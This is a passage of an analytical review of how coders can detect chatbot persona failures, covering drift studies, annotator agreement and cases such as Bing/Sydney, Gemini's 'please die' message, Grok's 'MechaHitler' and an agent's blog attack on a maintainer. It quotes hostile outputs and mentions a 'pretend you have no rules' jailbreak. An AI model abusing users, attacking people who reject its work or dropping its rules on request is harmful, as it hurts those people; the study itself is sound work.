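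Once the switch had happened, contradicting the agent, as the real user had done, restored normal conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions. In one failed attempt, the agent treated the correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul that did not concern it.

Even the apparent recoveries were mostly superficial, since nearly all of those agents still did not answer as Paul when the user asked who was speaking. Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes an identity that a model represents from one that it enacts. The model still represented Paul, in the sense that the conversation contained plenty of information about him and the model could use it to refer to him and respond sensibly. But it enacted Claude, because the "I" in its replies was Claude.

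A further experiment shows how easily this can stay hidden. When Fraile Navarro removed the agent's name from the original greeting, none of ten agents spoke of Paul as somebody else, but all ten then said they were Claude when asked directly.

A chatbot may reveal a changed identity only when somebody asks who it is or when a name prompts it to. If a complete transcript contains no identity claim, coders should record that marker as "absent", but its absence is poor evidence that the assigned persona was intact. A codebook could also ask coders to record whether the user ever asked who was speaking.

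Agents with intact instructions typically identified as Paul and mentioned Opus 4.5 as the underlying model. Some of the others said they were Claude and that Paul was the bot's name. Searching for names would not distinguish them, because both kinds of reply mention Paul and the underlying model. The replies differ in which of the two the agent treats as itself.

This difference made the first coding scheme unreliable. When three AI coders applied it to the same 17 sessions with intact instructions, their counts of agents identifying as Paul ranged from 6 to 17. A stricter scheme counted only replies that never mentioned the underlying model, and no reply in either group qualified. For the final scheme, the coders judged which identity each reply meant by "I", and all three gave identical answers. This scheme was developed from these same replies, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

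A user's screenshots could show even less than the session files, because Paul's software removed the automated codes before delivering messages. By Fraile Navarro's count, 9 of the 37 faulty replies would never have reached the user, and 19 others would have arrived without the stray code that revealed the fault.

These results come from one model and one software setup. The agent also shifted from an assigned character to Claude, the model's ordinary assistant identity. We don't know whether a hostile character could stay hidden in the same way.

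A chatbot can also show the opposite mismatch, giving the right identity but behaving differently. Across all 57 sessions in *ContextEcho*, answers to direct questions about identity stayed near the top of the scale while tone and stated preferences shifted. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had four models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. AI judges rated how strongly the symptoms came across from the text alone. Repeating the full persona during the conversation reduced the rate of drift by 35 to 38 percent, but no method they tried eliminated it. They also cite earlier work in which models stayed true to a persona when questioned directly but drifted from it in their spontaneous behaviour.

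These were assigned personas, and a simulated student whose symptoms fade is very different from a polite assistant that becomes hostile to someone. But the mismatch matters for coding, because a chatbot's behaviour may have changed even if it answers correctly when a user asks who it is.

### Hostility toward the user

When the models in Lu and colleagues' case studies drifted with distressed users, they became too devoted. Qwen promised an increasingly isolated user that it would be with them forever, which was harmful but hardly hostile.

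*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* tests hostility more closely, using ChatGPT 4.0. The researchers gave the chatbot the human turns from five filmed arguments over parking spaces, one by one and with the context, and had it answer them. As the disputes went on, ChatGPT increasingly matched the people's rudeness, though it often implied an insult rather than stating it. Desmarais (2026), in *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, reports that the researchers asked ChatGPT for the most plausible response.

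ChatGPT was playing the part that the researchers gave it, and a plausible reply in a shouting match is a rude one. The people in the recordings were not responding to ChatGPT, since their words were already fixed. The study therefore does not show a chatbot developing a grievance against its own user. It does suggest that rudeness can build up over a conversation, and that a coder who looks only for swear words will miss some of it.

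In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 48 conversations each. Over five turns, a user with a harmless request moved from frustration to insults and then to sustained abuse. On the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro said outright in 24 of its 48 conversations that it would not continue, and four of the models never said so. Claude Fable 5 usually stopped working on the request but always offered to help later.

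An assistant can do any of these things in character. The study had no category for returning an insult, so its results do not show whether any model returned one. Its judges also saw only one user message and one reply at a time, so they could not have spotted a grudge that ran through several replies.

In four conversations, a model refused outright to continue on the fourth turn. It did so again on the fifth turn in only one of them, although the abuse had got worse. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that a firm statement may not last even until the next reply.

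Coherent hostility toward the user therefore remains untested, and the closest supporting evidence is indirect. In Llama's activations, traits such as "petty" and "sarcastic" lie far from the default assistant, so a model that leaves the assistant persona could take on an unpleasant one. However, personas such as bards and ghosts also lie far from the default, so the new persona need not be unpleasant.

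### Whether the markers occur together

The best evidence for a link between markers comes from artificially pushing models along the Assistant Axis. Lu and colleagues assigned models jobs close to the assistant's own, such as economist or debugger, and asked them who they were. They then changed the models' activations to push them away from the assistant. Qwen gave its own name without the push, but with it gave both a new name and a false life story in one reply, introducing itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

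Of the three models, Llama was the most likely to take on a new persona, and its personas were evenly split between human and nonhuman. Gemma more often took on nonhuman personas, while Qwen usually took on human ones. When pushed very hard, Llama and Gemma began to write in a mystical, theatrical style, which suggests that a bizarre style and a new identity can come from the same shift.

This supports treating names and identity claims as possible signs of the same departure, but it does not show how often they occur together. The judge model counted a human name and a claimed human past under the same label. The researchers had also assigned the model a job and asked for its name in one of their questions. These experiments include no reported case of a chatbot taking up a new name unasked in an ordinary conversation, so the evidence for a new name as a marker comes only from artificial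 conditions.

No study measured all four markers in the same conversations.

| Study | Persistent stance | Identity claim | Alternate name | Hostility toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Up to 15 turns, through activations | Yes, in separate tests | Counted with identity claims | No |
| Fraile Navarro | Whether a lost identity returned | Yes | Whether it spoke as Paul or Claude | No |
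| *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* | 20 turns of text | No | No | Only negativity in a debate |
| *ContextEcho* | Several points in long sessions | Yes | Not reported separately | No |
| Leins and colleagues | 28 turns of an assigned portrayal | No | No | No |
| *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* | Rudeness across each dispute | No | No | Only in an assigned dispute |
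| Guey and colleagues | Five turns, for withdrawal only | No | No | No |

Where researchers looked at both identity and behaviour, one often changed without the other. The recovered agents in Paul's place behaved normally under the wrong identity, and the models in *ContextEcho* kept the right identity while their tone changed. Artificial pushes may produce several markers at once because they are much stronger than anything in a normal conversation. If so, an episode with several markers would be a more extreme departure than an episode with one, but nobody has tested this on real conversations. Until someone does, coders have little reason to discount a marker that is plainly present because another is absent.

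## What the markers show in six documented cases

Few experiments have tested chatbots' hostility toward users, but the public has seen a good deal of it. Six well-known cases are a useful test of the markers because the markers in each case rarely all support the same conclusion. The cases involve Bing's chatbot, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Tencent's Yuanbao, an Australian supermarket's assistant called Olive, and an AI agent that attacked a volunteer software maintainer. The public evidence ranges from a complete conversation for Gemini to customers' recollections for Olive.

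### Bing: several conversations, one reputation

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of testers in February 2023. Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, talked to it for two hours, and the newspaper published the transcript. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot kept saying it adored Roose and told him that his spouse did not love him. Fortune adds that it called itself Bing but sometimes went by Sydney, a code name its developers had used.

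The search assistant maintained a bizarre stance by repeatedly declaring its love for Roose, so the first marker is present. Hostility toward the user is absent, because the remark about Roose's marriage, though unkind, was part of the assistant's professed attachment to him. "Sydney" does not count as an alternate name because it was the provider's own name for the assistant.

Mollman (2023) reports that Roose admitted trying to push the system out of its comfort zone before it declared its love for him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the further a user teased the chatbot "down a hallucinatory path", the further it moved from reality.

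Microsoft's fullest explanation is in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. Microsoft found that in sessions of 15 or more questions (at least 30 turns if each message counts as one), the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone the company had not designed. Microsoft suggested two causes. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's questions.

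Microsoft's follow-up, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, announced a limit of five turns per session, after which the user had to start over. Microsoft counted a question and its reply as one turn, so five turns are ten messages. A coder comparing turn counts from two sources should first check how each source defines a turn. We can't tell from the limit which of the two causes was right, because ending a conversation early cuts off a hostile stance either way.

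Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, published a more detailed account of his own sessions. He had tried to reproduce the hostile exchanges that other people had posted, and simply reusing their prompts never worked. He then asked about Marvin von Hagen, the user whom Bing had reportedly called a threat after he published its rules. The chatbot told Thompson that von Hagen seemed "friendly and intelligent" and that it would not retaliate even if he harmed it. (It did then write several paragraphs about revenge when Thompson told it to pretend that it had no rules, but the text disappeared before he could save it.)

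The grudge against von Hagen didn't carry over to another user's thread. It may have been coherent within the original conversation, but it would be a mistake to record it as an attitude "Bing" had toward him.

In a new session, Thompson sympathised with the chatbot and asked what an AI that was its opposite would do to Kevin Liu, who had revealed the name Sydney. The chatbot called this AI "Venom". It said Venom might call Liu a bad person with no friends, then added that this would not be nice to say. A coder searching the transcript for malicious names would find "Venom", although in these replies the chatbot was using the name for another AI. It came closer to adopting the name when it wrote a dialogue between Sydney and Venom, with a smiling emoji after one speaker's lines and a devil emoji after the other's.

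"Riley" is a better example of an alternate name. The chatbot told Thompson that it sometimes liked to be called Riley, and he talked with it at length under that name. As Riley, it said that Sydney was constrained by rules and that Riley was much freer. This meets the test for an alternate name, and arguably the test for an identity claim too, though Thompson had spent the session looking for hidden characters.

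The chatbot was most clearly hostile in his last conversation before writing. He called it a girl and refused to apologise when it objected. It replied that he was not a good person, that it would block him and report him to its developers, and that it hoped he would learn from his mistakes. These remarks all express one grievance, which is explicit in the text.

Thompson also had to work to keep the Sydney persona going. Whenever he prompted a web search, the chatbot was likely to revert to its ordinary manner, which he attributed to the weight it gave its most recent answer. This fits well with Lu and colleagues' finding that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message. A reader who saw only the published excerpts might conclude that the persona persisted on its own, when Thompson was avoiding anything that would have ended it.

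Thompson's account covers several sessions, and he doesn't place Riley and the angry farewell in the same one. *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* lists hostile lines that different people received. These include the threats to von Hagen and "You have not been a good user", which the chatbot told someone who had asked about cinema times, during an argument about whether the year was 2022. Willison (2023) compiled a similar overview in *Bing*. A coder who treated all this as one event could record every marker as present, even if no single conversation had shown them all.

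### Gemini: a whole attitude in one message

In November 2024, Gemini told Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, to die. The conversation is public in full as Google's *Challenges and Solutions for Aging Adults*, a chat page that the user shared. It has 20 prompts and 20 replies. The user asked Gemini to rewrite paragraphs for a course on ageing, define some terms and answer quiz questions, and the first 19 replies are ordinary homework help. (One of them gives a wrong answer to a question about emotional abuse.)

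The last prompt contains two true-or-false questions, one about children in households headed by grandparents and one about whether people's social networks grow as they age. Gemini answered neither. In the thread's final message, it opened with "This is for you, human. You and only you", called the user a burden on society and a stain on the universe, and asked him to die.

Coherent hostility toward the user is present. Every sentence repeats the claim that this person is worthless, and the opening makes clear that the user is the target. The other markers are absent or can't be assessed. Gemini gave no name. Its use of the word "human" doesn't count as an identity claim, because the word implies that the speaker is not human, which is true of Gemini and consistent with how its provider presents it.

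Persistence is "not determinable" because the hostile reply was the last of the 20. The 19 normal replies before it show when the hostility began but not how long it would have lasted, so they don't support coding persistence as "absent", as some coders would prefer.

Other people apparently continued the shared chat to find out. PPC Land's *Google's Gemini AI model generates harmful messages urging user self-harm* describes screenshots from X of someone answering, "But I don't want to." In one draft reply, Gemini accepted that the user did not want to die, then argued that dying would be best for everyone. If the screenshots are genuine, the hostile text made further hostility likely, as the role-play account predicts.

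This evidence is weak, though. PPC Land relies on posts by X users, and its article describes the drafts inconsistently. In one place it says all three were harmful before a message about crisis support appeared, and in another it says the third draft was the supportive one. One of the users said that the harmful replies appeared "pretty often" when a prompt ended with a stray space, and that waiting or switching accounts stopped them. That suggests a technical fault at least as much as a character. These replies also went to other people, so they are evidence about what Gemini tended to do at that point in the conversation, and the original user's thread still contains only one hostile turn.

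CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports Google's statement that large language models can give "non-sensical responses" and that this was an example. Google also said that the message violated its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is fair if it means that the reply had nothing to do with the question. But the message itself makes sense, and a coder who accepted Google's description could miss the one marker that is clearly present.

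Reddy told CBS News that he did nothing to incite the reply. The shared chat supports his account, since it contains no request for abuse, a character or a story. Google did not respond to CBS News's specific questions about whether a user could manipulate Gemini into such an answer.

*Why is Gemini telling the user to die*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes two other explanations. One is that the conversation resembled a science-fiction plot in which an AI snaps after too many repetitive questions, so the model continued it with an "antihuman persona". This fits the word "human" in the reply, but it would fit almost any hostile message at the end of a long chat. The other is that Gemini was giving an example of verbal abuse, because the homework was partly about abuse. Six of the prompts do ask about abuse or neglect, and one includes a passage that defines emotional abuse as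 insulting, humiliating or threatening someone. However, neither of the last two prompts was about abuse, and nothing in the reply presents it as an example. Even the complete transcript isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

### Grok and Olive: names and claims with an outside source

Grok answers people who tag its account on X. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", the name of a villain in an old video game. The public record consists of posts from many separate threads, some of which survive only as screenshots because xAI deleted the originals. Most of the exchanges were short. Some users were plainly trying to provoke Grok, and in one widely shared exchange a user reportedly offered "MechaHitler" as one of two names to choose from.

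The name is easy to code as present because Grok used it for itself and xAI had not assigned it. It also counts as an identity claim, but a coder who records both markers has made only one observation. Persistence is harder to code because a name that appears in many threads may appear in only one reply in each. That pattern is recurrence rather than persistence, and it could come from a shared cause.

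xAI's explanation was of that kind. In its public apology, the company blamed a change to code that fed instructions to the bot, which it said was active for 16 hours and independent of the underlying language model. The instructions told Grok not to fear offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

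The name MechaHitler later reappeared for a different reason. According to xAI, its newer model, Grok 4, searched the web when people asked for its surname and found the viral posts about it. A coder who saw the name in the first week of headlines in July and again a week later might have concluded that the same character was back, but by xAI's account a different model had found coverage of its predecessor.

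Most of the notorious posts attacked Jewish people as a group rather than the user, who often seemed to welcome the attack. An incident coder should record this as serious harm, but it does not meet a marker defined by the chatbot's attitude toward the user.

Olive is the assistant of Woolworths, the Australian supermarket chain. In February 2026, customers reported that it had started talking about its mother while they were trying to get help. In at least one account, this happened after the customer gave a date of birth. The public evidence is mostly customers' descriptions on social media and in the press, which don't include a reliable count of turns or Olive's exact words before and after the remarks about its mother.

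Olive seemed to claim to be human when it mentioned having a mother, so the second marker is present. Woolworths said that a member of staff had written the lines about birthdays several years earlier to make Olive more personable, and that it had now removed them. Because the news stories appeared soon after Woolworths had announced an upgrade of Olive with Google's AI, a reader could easily have thought that a new model was inventing a life story, as BlenderBot 3 had done when it described a childhood in Dayton.

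If that is right, the provider had written a mother into Olive's persona, so the claim did not depart from that persona, even though it was false and customers found it bizarre. A coder could not have learned this from the customers' accounts, and could therefore code the marker correctly from the words alone and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Yuanbao and the software agent: hostility over a piece of work

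In January 2026, a user of Yuanbao posted screenshots on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. The user had asked for help changing some code and, by their own account, had not asked for role-play or used abusive language. Yuanbao insulted the user in some of its replies, telling them (in translation) to get lost and complaining about the request. Press accounts describe more than one insulting reply in the session, but the screenshots show only part of it, so it is unclear how many normal replies came between the insults.

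Tencent apologised. Citing its logs, it said that the replies were unrelated to anything the user had done, that no human had written them, and that they were a rare abnormal output from the model. Many readers had suspected a human because the insults sounded like an irritated programmer. But Yuanbao did not claim to be a person in the published screenshots, so a coder should not record an identity claim just because readers thought the replies sounded human.

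Whether the hostility was coherent depends on how much connection a coder requires between the remarks. Telling someone to get lost is just abuse, but complaining that their requests are a waste of time is a grievance, though a weak one, and several insults on that theme would express a single attitude. "Present" seems right based on the published text, but two careful coders would be most likely to disagree on this entry in the table below.

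The last case has much more text. In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it because the project wanted a human to do that task. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of "gatekeeping", speculated about his motives and used his past contributions against him. It linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected change and later published an apology.

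Both sides of the dispute were public, in the agent's posts and the project's discussion. They do not form an ordinary conversation, because the agent wrote in two places and, between its public messages, searched for material and made plans that outsiders could not see. If a coder treats the posts and comments as one exchange, the hostile stance persisted across them and then ended.

The agent's hostility was coherent, since it had a specific grievance and argued it at length. But Shambaugh was not its user, and someone else had set its task. A strict coder would therefore mark hostility toward the user as absent in the case with the most sustained personal attack of the six. The marker would be better if it covered anyone the system is dealing with.

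The operator came forward anonymously some days later, described the project as an experiment, and said they had neither told the agent to write the attack nor read it before it went out. The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality, which encouraged it to hold strong opinions and not to back down. Outsiders have little beyond the operator's word for how the agent was run, but the file affects the coding because it suggests that combativeness was part of the assigned persona.

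### The cases by marker

Bing has two rows because the evidence comes from different conversations. The Roose row follows Fortune's account, and the Thompson row combines several sessions. Quoted words are the chatbot's unless otherwise noted, and Yuanbao's are translated.

| Case | Persistent stance | Identity claim | Alternate name | Coherent hostility toward the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing with Roose | Present: "continually professing adoration" (Fortune's words) | Not determinable from Fortune's account | Absent: "Sydney" was the developers' code name | Absent: the attitude was adoration |
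| Bing with Thompson | Present: a long conversation as "Riley" | Present: as "Riley", described itself as freer than Sydney | Present: "Riley" | Present: "I don't think you are a good person" |
| Gemini | Not determinable: the hostile message ends the thread | Absent: "human" refers to the user | Absent | Present: "You are a burden on society" |
| Grok | Not determinable: mostly short, separate threads | Present: "MechaHitler" | Present: "MechaHitler" | Absent in the best-known posts, which attacked a group |
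| Yuanbao | Not determinable: the screenshots are a selection | Absent in the screenshots | Absent in the screenshots | Present, but thin: "get lost" |
| Olive | Not determinable from customers' accounts | Present: its "mother" | Absent: it remained "Olive" | Absent in customers' accounts |
| Software agent | Present, if its posts count as one exchange | Absent: it wrote openly as an AI | Absent: "MJ Rathbun" was its usual name | Present only if the maintainer counts as a user: "gatekeeping" |

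Persistence is the marker closest to the definition of a character failure, but public text leaves it undetermined more often than any other marker, in four of the seven rows. Names can be coded in every row, but only two rows contain a new name, and in both the user may have encouraged it.

### Which cases are character failures

Bing's conversation with Roose meets the working definition because for many turns the chatbot maintained a stance that Microsoft had not assigned it. The definition has no exception for provocation, so the case counts even if Roose pushed the chatbot into that stance. Microsoft clearly did not want the chatbot to court its users, however hard they pushed. A reader who thinks a character failure should be the system's own doing could still exclude the case. That reader would accept that the chatbot departed from its persona but disagree about who was responsible.

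Thompson's conversation as Riley probably qualifies too, but the same objection applies more strongly, because asking for hidden alter egos is close to asking for role-play. His angry farewell is harder to classify. It is a short outburst after a specific quarrel, and without the earlier part of that conversation, nobody can tell whether it ended a long hostile stretch or was most of the hostility.

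Gemini's message is an isolated harmful output, judged by the text that Reddy received. Of the six cases, it is the most likely to make a reader doubt the definition, because the message sounds so much like a different speaker. Someone who believes the follow-up screenshots could reasonably argue that the character had already changed and that the user left before it could say more. That argument relies on what the system would have done next, so a codebook that covers only what the chatbot wrote has to exclude it, even if it is correct.

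Whether Grok's posts show a character failure depends on what counts as a stretch of output. Within a single thread, most of the posts look like isolated harmful outputs that recurred. But the working definition doesn't require the stretch to fall within one conversation. If it covers all of the account's posts over those 16 hours, then a stance and a name did persist. The narrower reading seems better, because otherwise recurrence alone would be enough for a character failure. Still, the broader reading is defensible, because Grok posts from one public account, where replies to different people appear together and can influence later ones.

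It is also unclear what persona xAI had assigned to Grok. If Grok's instructions told it to match the tone of extremist posts, it was following them when it did so. xAI called the instructions a mistake and apologised for the result. This is decent evidence that the company did not intend this persona, although a company would apologise after a scandal even if it had intended the persona.

The agent's case raises the same problem with different parties. Its operator had written a combative personality, so a personal attack on someone who rejected its work may have been in character. The company that trained the underlying model presumably wanted a polite assistant that doesn't publish attacks on volunteers, and by that standard the agent departed from its persona completely. The working definition refers to the provider, which is clear enough when one company trains the model and runs the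 chatbot. When an operator adds a personality, coders need to record whose assigned persona they are using as the standard. Fraile Navarro's study of Paul used the operator's, and by that standard the agent's attack is at most a borderline character failure.

The Yuanbao case can't be classified without the rest of the session. Three insulting replies in a row would be a short character failure, but if they were scattered through an hour of normal help, they would look more like a recurring fault. Tencent's description of a rare abnormal output fits either explanation.

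Olive is the only case that seems clearly not to be a character failure, and that judgment depends on Woolworths' explanation. Without it, a coder would have seen a shopping assistant claim to have a human family, and would have had good reason to suspect a character failure.

### What famous cases leave out

One case is enough to show that a marker can mislead a coder, but these six can't establish how often that happens. Cases in which all four markers agree would have been less interesting as tests, so the amount of disagreement in the table reflects how the cases were selected.

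Publicity also biases the evidence, because people share screenshots when a chatbot gives itself a lurid name or tells a student to die, and journalists write about what people share. Markers such as alternate names and hostility will therefore be much more common among famous cases than among all departures from a persona. Paul's lapse, by contrast, involved one odd greeting that its user happened to investigate, and most failures like it probably go unnoticed.

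The cases also don't show how rare such conversations are. Microsoft reported that only about 1 percent of Bing's chats had 50 or more messages and that 71 percent of testers gave the new Bing's answers a thumbs-up. Neither figure measures hostility, but both suggest that the conversations in the news were far from typical of what Bing's testers saw. No company in the six cases published the number of users who received similar messages, though Tencent and Google presumably had logs they could have used to count them.

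Famous cases are also unusually well documented. Public outcry led Microsoft, xAI, Tencent and Woolworths to explain what happened, and in Olive's case the explanation reversed the natural reading of the text. An ordinary complaint may have no company statement, no shared chat and no second journalist checking the first one's report. Even for the Gemini case, the AI Incident Database entry is only a brief summary with a link to the conversation. A coder working on less famous events would have to mark many more cells "not determinable", or guess.

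## How well annotators agree when they have the whole conversation

A complete transcript is the best material for coders. It includes the user's messages, shows how long a stance lasted, and isn't limited to excerpts a journalist picked. If coders can't agree on a marker when they have the whole transcript, they probably won't code it accurately from a news article.

Three studies labeled features of chatbot conversations that resemble some of the markers, and published annotator agreement for each label. None had a label for hostility toward the user or for an adopted name, so some of the evidence applies only by analogy. Annotators often saw much less than a whole conversation, even when the researchers had all of it.

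### Claims of sentience and expressions of friendship

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues collected the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, the longest with 5,067 messages. The team wrote 28 codes for content such as a user's suicidal thoughts or a chatbot's claim to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message.

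To check the results, they drew 20 messages for each code, or 560 in all. The model had flagged half of these as matches, and the other half were chosen at random. Three human annotators from a pool of seven judged each message. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two coders, was 0.613 among the humans. Cohen's kappa between the model and the humans' majority judgment was 0.566.

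Agreement among the humans on individual codes ranged from -0.11 to 0.93, with an average of about 0.53. The codes in the table all apply to the chatbot's messages and are the closest to the four markers.

| What the chatbot does | Humans with one another (Fleiss' kappa) | Model with the human majority (Cohen's kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 0.792 | 0.886 |
| Uses metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 0.853 | 0.886 |
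| Misrepresents its abilities | 0.384 | 0.250 |
| Expresses romantic interest in the user | 0.600 | 0.898 |
| Expresses platonic affinity with the user | 0.111 | 0.028 |
| Helps or encourages the user to self-harm | 0.479 | 0.300 |

(The limitations section of the study gives 0.45 and 0.08 for misrepresented abilities. The values above come from its appendix.)

The sentience code is the closest to an identity claim. It applies when a chatbot explicitly claims or implies that it has mental or emotional states, or is conscious or alive. Figures of speech such as "I understand what you are saying" do not count. All three annotators agreed on 17 of the 20 messages, which is impressive for a concept this hard to define, but 20 messages is a very small sample. If one annotator had answered differently on two of the seven messages that everyone rejected, kappa would have been about 0.64.

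The code is also both broader and narrower than the marker. "I love you" counts as a claim of sentience, even from a chatbot that keeps its assigned name and job. But the codebook excludes a message in which a chatbot calls itself "the lattice, the echo, the spiral itself", because the message is not clearly about mental states, even though the chatbot is very clearly claiming to be something other than an assistant.

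Human agreement was only 0.341 on a parallel code, with nearly the same wording, for users who claim or imply that the chatbot is sentient. The good result therefore doesn't extend to sentience codes in general. A codebook for the markers would need its own test, even if it borrowed a definition that had worked elsewhere.

Platonic affinity was among the least reliable codes. It applies when the chatbot explicitly refers to or reinforces a non-romantic relationship, partnership or ongoing connection with the user. The three annotators agreed on only 10 of the 20 messages, and they all said yes to only one of those. They split on "Roger that, Commander Data", for example, which could be a private joke between friends or a simple acknowledgement. Coding hostility requires the same kind of judgment, because the coder has to decide whether a message expresses an attitude to this particular person.

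Agreement on romantic interest was much higher, at 0.600 among the human annotators, probably because people and chatbots tend to express it explicitly. Agreement on hostility may also depend on how explicit it is. Annotators would have little trouble agreeing on Gemini's message telling a student that he was a burden on society, but they could disagree about a curt refusal from Bing as much as they did about "Roger that".

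Moore and colleagues had no code for names, although names occur in their logs. The codebook's example of a metaphysical theme is a chatbot that introduces itself as "The Mirror". A coder following the codebook would record the mysticism but not the name. In another log, the chatbot asked the user to refer to it by the persona of an artificial general intelligence. The logs could have been used to test the alternate-name marker, but the researchers will not release them in full, to protect the participants.

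### How favourable the test was

Several features of this test made agreement easier. The annotators had co-written the study and knew the codebook well, and the team had revised the codes over three rounds of annotation. Each code came with up to 12 examples of messages that fitted it and messages that did not, usually with reasons.

Mixing flagged and random messages also raised the overall agreement. Agreement among the humans was 0.613 overall, but 0.444 on the flagged half and 0.555 on the random half. By majority vote, about 59 percent of the flagged messages matched their code, compared with 9 percent of the random ones. Annotators can therefore raise the overall figure by telling the two groups apart, which is easier than settling the doubtful messages within each group.

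However, the test was harder than it needed to be in one way, because each annotator saw only the message in question and the three before it, even though the study had whole conversations. That is enough to judge a claim of sentience, but not to notice that a complaint in the latest reply first appeared twenty messages earlier. The study's agreement figures therefore apply only to short extracts.

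The model's mistakes were mostly false positives. It flagged 116 of the 369 messages that the human majority rejected, but missed only 8 of the 191 that the majority coded as matches. On the random half of the sample, the humans confirmed 19 of the 49 messages it flagged. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or as a filter before human annotation. This caution matters even more for a rare marker, because a coder that flags too much could fill a database with false reports of hostile episodes.

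### Why an earlier study found less agreement

In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied 14 human-like behaviours in four chatbots. A language model played the user in 960 conversations with each chatbot, each with five user messages and five replies. Three other models checked each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a simple count measured the last one, the use of words like "I" and "we".

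The researchers also asked 37 professional raters to label a sample of 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. Alpha was 0.274 for sentience, 0.307 for emotions, and 0.488 for personal relationships, such as having a family. The highest value was 0.616, for claims to a personal history. All 13 values fall below 0.67, the customary minimum for even tentative conclusions.

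The gap between 0.274 and 0.792 for sentience is too large for the choice of statistic to explain, since the two statistics usually give similar values when every item has the same number of ratings. The definitions are a likelier cause. Ibrahim and colleagues adapted theirs from dictionaries, and "the condition of being sentient, susceptible to sensations, and conscious" is little help to a rater judging a borderline remark. Moore and colleagues listed what to include and exclude. Their annotators had also written the codebook, while the earlier study used outside raters.

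The instructions may also have confused the raters. They described the messages as coming from "a conversation between two people", User A and User B. Any person is sentient, so a rater could have wondered what User B would have to write to claim sentience. Coders of incident reports would know that they were reading a chatbot's words, so they might do better. But nobody has tested these explanations separately. Agreement among newly recruited coders with a one-line definition may be closer to 0.274 than to 0.792.

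The result for personal history is more encouraging. The definition covers location, childhood memories, life events and milestones, all of which appear in the text as concrete claims. These should be easier to code than claims about feelings. A rater can point to the claim when a chatbot says it grew up in Dayton, but it is less clear whether a chatbot that says it "really gets" the user has claimed a feeling.

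Another behaviour shows the difficulty with rare labels. Raters agreed 95.57 percent of the time on whether a reply explicitly referred to a friendship or romance with the user, but alpha was only 0.101. These figures imply that raters said yes about once in forty times, so chance alone would produce about 95 percent agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately added examples of rarer behaviours, but this one was still too rare for the test to be very informative.

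The judge models agreed with the human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another. Because the raters disagreed so much about sentience, a model could match that rate and still code sentience unreliably.

### Tagging turns before judging the conversation

When a whole conversation is hard to judge, one remedy is to ask smaller questions about each message first. Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried this in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They tested two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, as annotators on 10,000 conversations, using eight types of failure, including confident errors and repetitive loops.

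The models first assigned the failure types directly from the transcripts, and kappa between them was 0.52. The researchers then had the models tag individual turns with 63 signals, 50 about the chatbot, such as contradicting itself, and 13 about the user, such as expressing frustration. When the annotators assigned the types from a short report of these tags, without seeing the transcript, kappa rose to 0.81. For the simpler question of whether a conversation had failed and whether the user had noticed, it rose from 0.62 to 0.84.

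Agreement hardly differed for one label, "the drift", with a kappa of 0.28 when annotators read the transcripts and 0.32 when they read the signal reports. The study defines drift as a conversation's gradual or abrupt loss of connection to the user's original goal, which is different from persona drift. The label would apply to an assistant that stays polite but wanders from tax advice into the history of taxation, and would not apply to a chatbot that insults the user in every reply while still answering the question.

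Rarity alone does not explain the poor result for "the drift". The models agreed on at least 93 percent of conversations, mostly because both marked it absent. In "the death spiral", the chatbot keeps repeating itself despite the user's corrections. The models agreed even more often that this was absent, yet kappa was 0.68 from the transcripts and 0.80 from the reports. Repetition is easy to see in the text, whereas a coder of drift has to decide what the user wanted and how far the chatbot can stray from it before it counts as drift.

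Coding persona drift requires a similar judgment, but about the assigned persona instead of the user's goal. This is only an analogy, but it and the disagreement among the judge models in *ContextEcho* are both reasons to expect poor agreement if a codebook asks how far a chatbot has moved from its persona. Coders would probably agree more about a definite event, such as whether the chatbot refused to return to the task.

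### Why a shared report can raise agreement without raising validity

The improvement from 0.52 to 0.81 is less impressive than it looks, because both annotators worked from the same report. The report pooled the tags of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and noted where they agreed. The hardest part of the reading was therefore done before the annotators chose a failure type, and they could disagree only about what the report implied, not about what was in the conversation.

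Suppose two coders use such a report to look for alternate names, and the list of signals contains nothing about names. A chatbot that has called itself Riley for an hour will leave no trace of it in the report. Both coders will mark the name "absent" every time, and their perfect agreement will say nothing about the conversation. A mistaken tag can do the same damage, because it misleads both coders in the same way. (A news article can have this effect too, if its headline tells every coder that the chatbot was hostile.)

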